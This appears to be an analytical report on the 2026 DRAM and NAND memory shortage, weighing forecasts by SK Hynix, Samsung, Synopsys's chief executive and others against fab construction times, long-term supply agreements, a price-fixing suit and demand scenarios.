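| 29 October | Samsung | supply still tight in 2028 |

The conglomerate SK Group controls SK Hynix, so the group chairman's forecast in March was an insider's view. In October, SK Hynix itself adopted his date of 2030. Headlines and summaries differ on whether the shortage would last "until" or "through" that year. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) has "until" in the headline and "through" in the text. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) also has "through 2030", which would take the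 shortage to the end of that year.

SK Hynix gave two supply-side reasons for expecting a worse shortage: advanced manufacturing processes are getting harder, and fabs take time to build. According to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, chief financial officer Kim Woo-hyun also expected cloud providers' capital spending to grow by more than 60% in 2027 and the electrical power they had secured to more than double. He expected the DRAM demand that the industry could meet to grow by around 25% in 2027, slightly faster than the company had forecast for 2026. The company's argument for a worse shortage therefore depends on total demand growing even faster.

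Investors were less sure. Ganglani reported that SK Hynix's shares rose 10.9% on the day of its October results but remained just over 50% below their mid-year peak, because investors feared that delays in building data centers and doubts about returns would slow AI spending. The day before the results, the Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's exports could be as much as $100 billion below earlier forecasts if big American technology companies cut back. The shares may have fallen for reasons other than an expected glut, but investors confident of scarcity through 2030 would have had little reason to sell so heavily.

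Samsung said on its October call that its forecast for 2028 drew on the views of various market researchers, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*. Some of those researchers get much of their information from the memory makers, as TrendForce does for its price surveys. Agreement between Samsung and the researchers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

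Samsung expected the industry to invest much more in 2027, but said that little of that money would increase memory output in 2028, because fabs take so long to build and equip. The next two generations of HBM will also have larger chips and more layers of metal wiring, so each bit of HBM will displace even more conventional DRAM. The point about construction time is persuasive for money spent in 2027, but several fabs begun earlier, including Micron's in Taiwan and Idaho, should be adding output in 2028.

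### The new fabs

SK Hynix's plans have moved forward since January. The first column of dates below comes from the company's results release, SK Hynix (2026), and the second from reports of its October call.

| Site | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju | reach full capacity "at an early stage" | full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| Yongin, first fab | under construction, for the medium to long term | starts up and expands output in 2027 |
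| M17, Cheongju | not in the release | building shell ahead of schedule |

M15X is the only one of the three to add output in 2026, but it will do little directly for buyers of ordinary memory. SK Hynix is using it to make more HBM4, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026). The company is also building packaging plants in Cheongju and Indiana, but these, like Micron's in Singapore, will not increase chip output.

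Like Micron's new fab, the Yongin fab will open with only some of its machines, so it will not add much supply until some time after it starts up. SK Hynix is building the shells of its new fabs sooner than planned, but it will open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026). Building the shell is the slowest step, so finishing it early could let the company respond faster to demand in 2028 or 2029, though the company could also leave the building half empty.

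Samsung said in January that it would spend more in 2026 to use new fabs and cleanroom space and to speed up its newest DRAM and NAND processes, according to a second Digital Today report. It has begun running the cleanroom and moving in equipment at its best-known new site, in Taylor, Texas. That fab will not ease the memory shortage because it belongs to Samsung's foundry business, which makes processors and other chips to customers' designs.

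### How the long-term agreements work

Buyers were already asking for longer commitments in January, when Samsung said on its call that customers hoped to secure HBM for "2027 and beyond" (The Korea Times, 2026). By late October, Samsung and SK Hynix had both signed multi-year agreements with their largest customers.

| | SK Hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Customers signed | 14 | 10, with 10 more in talks |
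| Usual length | five years | several years |
| Share of capacity | over 50% in 2027 and 2028 | target of 60–70% in 2030 |

The Samsung figures come from 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*. The 60–70% is Samsung's goal for the share of its memory that buyers will have reserved in 2030, not the share reserved today. Micron's customers have committed to more than 75% of its 2027 output.

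SK Hynix's agreements fix a volume and let the price follow the market within a negotiated range. For example, if the range were 60 to 120 (invented numbers), the customer would pay 120 when the market price rose to 150 and 60 when it fell to 40.

In that second case the customer would save 20 on every unit by buying elsewhere. SK Hynix therefore takes deposits and other guarantees, so that purchase plans become real orders. A deposit of 10 per unit would not by itself hold a customer who could save 20, but a customer who broke the contract would also risk a lawsuit and low priority for supply in the next shortage. No price fall has tested these agreements yet.

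Both sides had reasons to sign. A cloud provider that has paid for land, power and AI processors loses far more from an idle data center than from expensive memory. SK Hynix said in January that its customers saw memory as a bottleneck in building data centers. A memory maker has to commit to a fab years before it can sell the output, and in past busts makers had to accept whatever price buyers offered. The agreements give makers a minimum price and a better idea of how much to build. They may therefore eventually increase supply, though for now they leave less for other buyers.

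SK Hynix went further and called its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029. That claim counts both signed agreements and volumes still under discussion, which customers could still decide not to buy. The company said the discussions were based on customers' specific purchasing plans and were very likely to lead to sales. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판* (박, 2026) reports that signed agreements cover only a little over half of capacity in 2027 and 2028, and that SK Hynix intends to keep them at about that level.

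Another widely repeated claim from the call, that customers wanted more than twice what SK Hynix could supply, came in an answer about HBM and does not describe the whole memory market. Some customers were also moving from stacks of 12 chips to stacks of 8, which SK Hynix explained as a way to build more AI processors from a limited amount of HBM. This is some evidence for the claim beyond the orders themselves, because redesigning a product around less memory is expensive, while inflating an order costs a customer little.

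### What is left for other buyers

Long-term agreements concentrate the shortage on buyers without them, but do not change the total supply of memory. In the example below, makers produce 100 units, customers want 120, and customers with agreements receive everything they contracted for.

| Units under agreements | Units left for others | Units others want | Others' shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 17% |
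| 50 | 50 | 70 | 29% |
| 70 | 30 | 50 | 40% |

The industry is 20 units short in every row. Without agreements, the market would balance if all customers cut their purchases by a sixth. With 70 units under contract, the remaining customers would have to cut theirs by two-fifths. Prices outside the agreements can therefore rise steeply even when the overall shortage is modest, and can fall quickly if those customers reduce their demand.

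SK Hynix says it will use its uncontracted capacity according to market conditions. In a shortage, that probably means selling to whoever pays most, which would hurt makers of cheap phones and PCs. Samsung is extending its agreements beyond data centers to phone, car and network-equipment companies, so a large phone maker may be protected while a smaller rival is not.

The agreements also make "shortage" harder to define. A cloud provider with a five-year contract may receive all the memory it ordered at a capped price in the same month that a small PC maker cannot buy any. SK Hynix, like Micron, could also remain "sold out" under its contracts after the shortage had ended. If its customers had ordered too much, the surplus would first appear as rising inventories at the cloud providers, and perhaps as memory resold on the spot market.

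### Whether the makers held back supply

American buyers of products containing DRAM sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in June 2026, accusing them of conspiring to restrict supply. According to MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026), the buyers allege that the three companies cut production at the same time, coordinated "a pivot to HBM", and reduced conventional supply further as prices soared. The buyers also cite Micron's closure of Crucial, its consumer memory brand. Financial News (2026) reported that Micron had said it was reducing a lower-margin business to serve demand from AI.

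Samsung and the predecessor of SK Hynix pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002 and were fined $300 million and $185 million respectively, while Micron escaped penalties by cooperating, according to TrendForce. American courts have since twice declined to infer a conspiracy from the makers' parallel production cuts, according to *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* (James, 2026). If each company cuts output because it sees the same falling prices, or because it expects its rivals to cut too, buyers pay more but nobody has broken antitrust law. The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and this time they rely on the move to HBM.

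The makers called the suit a "repackaged version" of one that an appeals court had rejected, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. In mid-November Judge Noël Wise disagreed and let the case continue. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026) reports that she found the conspiracy claim plausible and the case different from the one the appeals court ruled on in 2022. She compared the makers to "hawks flying in formation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*. She has not found that the makers colluded, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the buyers' allegations, if true, would support a claim.

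The move to HBM is weaker evidence of a conspiracy than it first appears, because HBM was the more profitable product when the makers committed their 2026 capacity, and each had its own reason to make more of it. Samsung's management said after its first-quarter results that conventional DRAM now had higher margins than HBM and that the gap would narrow in 2027, according to S&P Global (2026). If the makers had agreed to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM, they should have kept shifting wafers to HBM even after conventional DRAM became more profitable. Instead, Korean media reported by the end of June that SK Hynix was moving capacity back to conventional DRAM.

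SK Hynix was shipping memory as soon as it made it, so its low inventories rule out hoarding, but it could still have chosen to make less. The makers' investment is better evidence of such a choice. In January SK Hynix promised "capex discipline" and planned to keep capital spending at around 35% of revenue. In October it planned to spend at least 40 trillion won in 2026, up from about 30 trillion. Its revenue for the first nine months was 236.5 trillion won, and if the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 341 trillion. Spending of 40 trillion would be about 12% of that. The company plans to return around 100 trillion won to shareholders for the same year, though much of that comes from a one-off gain on its stake in the NAND maker Kioxia.

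Samsung increased its spending faster. Its chip division plans to invest 76.8 trillion won in 2026, 62% more than the 47.5 trillion recorded in Samsung's *FY 2025 CAPEX Results* (2026). That is still less than the 106.5 trillion won the division earned in operating profit in the third quarter alone, and the investment covers foundry chips as well as memory.

Neither company is short of money, but neither could have ended the shortage in 2026 by spending more. Like Micron, they would have had to start a fab years earlier, when memory makers were recovering from the 2023 glut and had little reason to build. SK Hynix has also brought its construction forward, which a company trying to prolong the shortage would have no reason to do.

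Restraint by suppliers is a stronger explanation for a shortage in the years ahead. SK Hynix planned to open cleanrooms in stages to reduce the risk of making too much memory, and the agreements give it a secure income while it waits. After so many busts, a company can reasonably be this cautious without coordinating with its rivals. Construction times explain the shortage of 2026 much better than they would explain one in 2030, because by then SK Hynix will have had four years to fill the shells it is building now. The length of the shortage will depend partly on how quickly it chooses to fill them.

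## The Synopsys chief executive said the shortage would last through 2027

Sassine Ghazi is the chief executive of Synopsys, an American company that makes software for designing chips. In an interview that CNBC published on 26 January 2026, he said the shortage would continue through 2026 and 2027. He will probably be right about DRAM, though that shortage may end only a few months after 2027, and he may well be wrong about NAND flash.

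### What Ghazi told CNBC

Ghazi said that most of the leading makers' memory was going straight into AI infrastructure and that they had no spare capacity for other products, which left those markets short of memory (Lee, 2026, *AI data centers are snapping up memory chips*). New capacity would take at least two years to come online. "Now it's a golden time for the memory companies," he said (Lahiri, 2026, *AI Is Eating World's Memory*).

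At the start of their articles, Lee writes that the shortage could persist "until 2027" and Lahiri writes that it should last "through at least 2027". Both then report that Ghazi himself forecast a shortage through 2026 and 2027, so he is right only if memory is still short at the end of December 2027.

Ghazi also said that phone and PC prices were already rising, and Lenovo's chief financial officer, Winston Cheng, expected the increases to reach cheaper products first. Both were right. In early December 2026, Android Authority reported an IDC forecast that the average smartphone price would rise about 29% in 2026, while shipments of phones and of PCs would each fall about 14% and then fall again in 2027. IDC expects about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Expensive phones have been affected too. Apple raised the price of its iPhone 18 Pro models by $100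 and then reportedly ordered fewer parts for them, according to Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. "Starved" was too strong a word for the market as a whole, since most phones and PCs still got their memory, but it fairly describes the cheapest phones.

### What Synopsys could see

Engineers use Synopsys's software to lay out a chip's circuits and check them before manufacturing. The company also licenses ready-made circuit blocks, and it bought Ansys, which makes software for simulating physical effects such as heat. In July Ghazi claimed that "there is no chip today that is designed without Synopsys" (Fireside Alpha, 2026, *Synopsys (Sassine Ghazi)*). Cadence and Siemens sell competing tools, so he presumably meant that every chip project uses Synopsys somewhere.

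This gave him an early view of what AI chips would need. A company designs an AI processor years before selling it, and the design determines how much HBM will sit beside the processor. Synopsys also deals with the memory makers. It runs a conference for memory companies and has listed Micron's senior vice president for DRAM engineering as a speaker.

But a design shows how much memory one processor needs, not how many processors cloud providers will buy in 2027. Synopsys's tools would not have shown Ghazi the memory makers' orders, inventories or construction schedules either. His two-year figure for new capacity was probably the common estimate in the industry.

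Ghazi had less at stake than the memory makers. Synopsys gains nothing directly from expensive memory, and it loses if phone and PC companies respond to high prices by designing fewer chips. But it does well when companies spend heavily on new chips, so he had a reason to sound confident about AI. In the quarter Synopsys reported in August, its revenue rose 42.4% from a year earlier to $2.48 billion. *Synopsys lifts 3QFY26 sales, raises full-year outlook* (Chang, 2026) linked that growth to the AI boom, although part of it came from Ansys, which Synopsys had owned for only about two weeks of the earlier quarter.

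### Gartner and Intel

Four days before the interview, Gartner forecast "a sustained shortage until 2027" for memory and storage, AI processors and connectivity chips in *4Q25 Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a report for supply-chain managers by Masters (2026). If "until 2027" meant until the start of that year, Gartner expected a shorter shortage than Ghazi did, and its forecast is about to prove too short for DRAM. It is too early to judge the forecast if Gartner meant until the end of 2027.

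Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gave much the same date as Ghazi on 3 February. He told a Cisco conference that two key memory companies had told him "There's no relief until 2028", according to Bass (2026), in *Intel CEO says no memory shortage relief until 2028*. Tan was repeating the memory makers' view, so his remark is not a second opinion on their forecasts, although press reports presented it as Intel's own forecast. It does show what the makers were telling a large customer in private, which was more specific than what Samsung and SK Hynix had told investors a few days earlier.

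Tan also had a business reason to talk about memory. Intel is the largest maker of PC processors, and a PC company buys fewer processors when it cannot get memory.

By September he thought the shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026, according to Fan (2026), in *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*. He may again have been repeating someone else's view, since SK Hynix's chief executive had already said 2027 would be the worst year, as Tom's Hardware reported in July in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*.

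### How long a new fab takes

Ghazi's forecast that the shortage would last through 2027 follows almost directly from his estimate that new capacity takes two years to build. A memory maker that decided to build on the day of the interview, in late January 2026, would not have the new capacity until late January 2028.

Two years is at the short end of published estimates. ExcessChip's *Intel Warns Global Memory Chip Shortage Could Last Until 2028*, an article from a chip vendor, gives 18–24 months for an expansion and at least two years from the first investment to mass production. The consultancy Deloitte estimates three to five years to build a memory fab and scale up production. The estimates differ partly because they start and stop at different points. A maker that already owns a suitable building can skip the slowest stages, and a fab produces its first wafers long before it reaches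 full output.

A chipmaker building a factory from scratch first needs a site with permits and enough electrical power. Builders then put up the shell and fit out the cleanroom, and engineers install the machines. After producing the first wafers, the chipmaker spends months improving the yield, which is the share of chips that work. Customers then test samples, a step called qualification.

The durations below are illustrative. They add up to the two ends of Deloitte's range, counting from a decision in January 2026.

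| Stage | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| Site, permits and power | 6 months | 12 months |
| Shell and cleanroom | 15 months | 24 months |
| Installing the first machines | 6 months | 9 months |
| First wafers and better yield | 6 months | 9 months |
| Customer qualification | 3 months | 6 months |
| Total | 36 months | 60 months |
| Approved chips on sale | January 2029 | January 2031 |

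A maker with a prepared site could skip the step in the first row, which would bring the quick project forward to July 2028. A maker with an empty cleanroom could skip the first two steps and have chips on sale between April 2027 and January 2028.

Micron's Taiwanese plant, which it bought with a cleanroom in place, was due to make meaningful shipments in mid-2027, while its New York site was due to produce its first wafers in 2030. The estimate of "at least two years" was therefore about right for a maker that already had a building, but very optimistic for one that still had to build on an empty site.

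The argument covers only decisions made in 2026, but makers had started several fabs before then, and in July TrendForce described new fabs at all three big makers as coming online. Herbst reports that Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects new fabs to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028. If they do so in late 2027 and demand has stopped growing by then, the shortage could end before Ghazi's date, even if no maker builds faster than he said.

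Deloitte says new supply will not come online until 2029 or 2030, which is hard to reconcile with those schedules unless it means only supply from the recent increase in investment. Deloitte expects the three big makers' combined capital spending to rise by nearly 340% between 2024 and 2027, and most of that money is too recent to have produced a working fab.

The length of a shortage also depends on demand, which can fall and end the shortage even if no new fabs are built. Deloitte says that in past cycles new demand pushed memory prices up for 12 to 18 months. The present surge began in autumn 2025, so if it followed that pattern it would end by about spring 2027. Deloitte expects it to last longer because advanced memory capacity now takes more time and money to build.

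### How much cloud spending grew after January

Deloitte expected the largest cloud providers to spend over $1 trillion on capital projects in 2026, more than double what they had planned in January. Ghazi could not have known this when he spoke. If demand doubled, his forecast became much more likely to be right within a few months, but for a reason he had not given.

But the January figure is a poor starting point. In August TrendForce projected that the major cloud providers' capital spending would rise 98% in 2026. If the two firms count roughly the same companies, spending in 2025 was about $500 billion, so a January plan of under $500 billion would have meant no growth. Several companies had probably not yet announced their full budgets for 2026.

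Capital spending can also rise without adding equipment. If memory accounts for 20% of a data center's cost and memory prices quadruple, the owner spends 60% more for the same data center with the same amount of memory.

How much of the growth in spending this explains depends on memory's share of that spending, and estimates vary widely. Deloitte cites roughly 30% for 2026 and 36% for 2027, while TrendForce gives 47% and 68%. Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, links to a report that Morgan Stanley expects cloud capital spending of $1.2 trillion in 2027, more than half of it on memory.

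TrendForce expected total spending to rise another 50% in 2027. Based on the shares it gave, the table below shows how much would be left for everything else, with total spending in 2025 set at 100.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

Spending on processors, buildings, power and networks would fall by about 9% while spending on memory more than doubled. Cloud providers have little use for extra memory without extra processors, so this could not last long. Either TrendForce's share for 2027 was too high, or memory was becoming expensive enough to hold back data center construction and therefore demand for memory. With Deloitte's shares and the same totals, spending on everything except memory would rise by 37%.

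On 25 November, TrendForce cut its forecasts for 2027 sales to about $1.15 trillion for DRAM and $419 billion for NAND flash, 권 reported. These would still be increases of 69% and 29%, but much of the DRAM increase would come from price rises that have already happened during 2026.

### What forecasters expect of 2027

On 18 November, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would keep rising throughout 2027, but more slowly each quarter. The table starts from a price of 100 in the last quarter of 2026 and compounds TrendForce's quarterly figures, which EconoTimes reported.

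| Quarter of 2027 | Forecast rise | Price at the low end | Price at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5–10% | 105 | 110 |
| Second | 3–8% | 108 | 119 |
| Third | 0–5% | 108 | 125 |
| Fourth | 0–5% | 108 | 131 |

At the low end, prices would stop rising in the middle of the year. Counterpoint also expects them to stabilize around midyear, after smaller increases through the first quarter.

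Nine days later, TrendForce published a more cautious outlook. In its central case, prices rise more slowly during 2027 and may be flat in the second half, and the first broad fall comes in the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). In its weaker case, the first fall comes in the last quarter of 2027.

If contract prices first fall in early 2028, Ghazi can fairly say that the shortage lasted through 2027. A fall one quarter earlier, in October 2027, would be strong evidence against him, particularly if makers were also filling all their orders and rebuilding their stocks. Flat prices in the second half of 2027 would be the hardest result to judge and would require looking at makers' deliveries and inventories.

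Companies that sell memory expect a longer shortage. TrendForce's central case has prices falling at least two years before SK Hynix expects the shortage to end. Morales (2026) also pointed out this disagreement in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. Gerry Chen, who runs Team Group, a Taiwanese company that builds modules from memory chips it buys, said on 2 November that the worst period would last until the end of June 2027. He did not expect prices to fall during the year, or supply and demand to balance before the second half of 2028.

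Chen gains from rising prices because Team Group, a module maker, can sell products built from chips it bought for less. Its gross margin rose from 42.8% to 49.3% in one quarter, Herbst reported. But Chen also buys memory, and his account of buying it is more telling than his forecast. He said Team Group could not get the full volume in its supply contracts and had to buy the rest on the spot market at prices 30–50% higher. So in autumn 2026 chip makers were still leaving some orders unfilled, at least for smaller customers.

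He also said that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip had risen from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The chip's average spot price in late November was $60.33, about 26% above that contract price. That premium is a little below the range Chen gave, as would be expected if spot prices have fallen slightly since he spoke.

Deloitte, which does not sell memory, gave a date as late as the memory makers' own. It wrote that tight supply might persist until 2029 or even 2030. But it assumed that cloud providers' demand would continue, and it was writing in the summer, before buyers had begun to reconsider their plans.

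Stock analysts are more worried about 2028 than 2027. According to a report linked from Yicai's page, Goldman Sachs thinks 2027 may be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, but it has cut its target prices for Samsung and SK Hynix shares because it is cautious about 2028. Jeff Pu of GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, expects DRAM prices to peak in 2027 and halve in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. Neither forecast contradicts Ghazi, who did not comment on 2028.

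TrendForce, however, expects contract prices for NAND flash to fall from early 2027, as Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026) reported. Ghazi may have had DRAM in mind, since he spoke of memory in general and Lahiri's account of the interview singles out HBM. Gartner's forecast explicitly included storage. If TrendForce is right, a shortage of NAND flash would last "until 2027" only in the strict sense that it ends around the start of that year, well short of "through 2027".

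### Will makers meet only 60% of demand?

The most alarming figure for 2027 comes from Nikkei Asia. Mujtaba's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027* quotes it as saying that the top American and South Korean suppliers are raising production "at a pace that will meet only about 60% of demand". The natural reading is that customers will get 60 of every 100 chips they want in late 2027.

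According to Mujtaba, memory-chip production would have to grow 12% a year in 2026 and 2027 to meet demand, while Counterpoint estimates that it is growing by 7.5%. The makers are therefore probably on course to deliver about 60% of the growth that the market needs (7.5 / 12 = 62.5%), which suggests a much milder shortage than if they could meet only 60% of total demand.

The initial gap between supply and demand makes a large difference. If both started at 100, two years of growth at 7.5% would take supply to about 116, and two years at 12% would take demand to about 125, so makers would meet 92% of demand. If demand instead started 10% above supply, the gap that TrendForce's Avril Wu estimated in December 2025, they would meet about 84%.

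Prices also suggest a shortfall of less than 40%. A gap of around 10% between supply and demand was enough to nearly double contract prices in the first quarter of 2026. If customers could get only 60% of what they wanted, TrendForce would probably be forecasting a much larger rise than 8–31% for the whole of 2027.

Even the milder reading depends on a disputed rate of supply growth. Counterpoint's figure is 7.5%, but Micron and SK Hynix both expect the industry's supply to grow by more than 20% in 2026. If they are right, and 12% is enough to meet demand, there should be no shortage by the end of 2027. Since the makers expect a worse shortage than the milder reading implies, they must believe that demand is growing much faster than 12%.

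### What could end the shortage sooner

Chinese makers are the most likely source of extra supply. Mujtaba wrote that CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes NAND flash, were working on three new fabs that would double their total output. EconoTimes reported in November that most of China's planned capacity should be available within two years. TrendForce had said in December 2025 that CXMT's expansion would slow until its new facilities were finished. Much of the increase should therefore arrive in 2027 and 2028.

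If CXMT's share of DRAM output is close to its 9.5% share of revenue, doubling its output would add about 10% to the world's supply, as much as the shortfall of December 2025. Spread over two years, that is about 5% a year, which is slower than demand is growing. American cloud providers may also be unwilling or unable to use Chinese memory. CXMT could still help them indirectly, because every phone or PC maker that switches to its chips leaves more of Samsung's and Micron's output for other buyers.

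권 reported that the Chinese company YMTC already had 14% of worldwide NAND flash shipments in the second quarter, which made it the third-largest maker by Counterpoint's count, and that TrendForce has noticed it becoming more flexible in price negotiations.

A cut in AI spending could ease the shortage much faster than a new fab. If data centers buy 70% of memory output and cut their purchases by 15%, they free 10.5% of output at once. Phone and PC makers, who buy the other 30%, would have to cut their purchases by more than a third to free as much.

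TrendForce reported on 27 November that companies in the supply chain were re-examining their plans for 2027 and 2028, and that DRAM buying had slowed slightly. Yicai lists three reasons: changes in American policy could delay data center construction, Nvidia might change how it finances neoclouds (smaller companies that rent out AI computing), and international tensions could affect where advanced chips go and who can rent computing power. TrendForce did not yet know how much any of these would reduce demand.

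Samsung has played down the risk from neoclouds. Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy for its chip division, told a Morgan Stanley conference on 18 November that they were a limited part of the market, at about 8%. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and 8% is not small. If neoclouds buy about that share of memory, they would free nearly as much supply as the market lacked a year ago if they stopped buying.

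So far, other buyers have quickly taken any DRAM that became available, as North American cloud providers did when Chinese providers cut their orders this autumn. GeekRadar notes that for TrendForce's weaker case to happen, server builders would have to order less and buyers throughout the supply chain would have to start using up their stocks.

A small fall in memory use can cause a large fall in orders if customers also run down their stocks. Suppose a cloud provider uses 100 units of memory a quarter and keeps another 50 in reserve. It then slows its building program, needs only 90 units for the quarter, and decides that a reserve of 30 is enough. It takes 20 units from the reserve and orders 70. Its orders fall by 30% that quarter, although its use of memory falls by only 10%.
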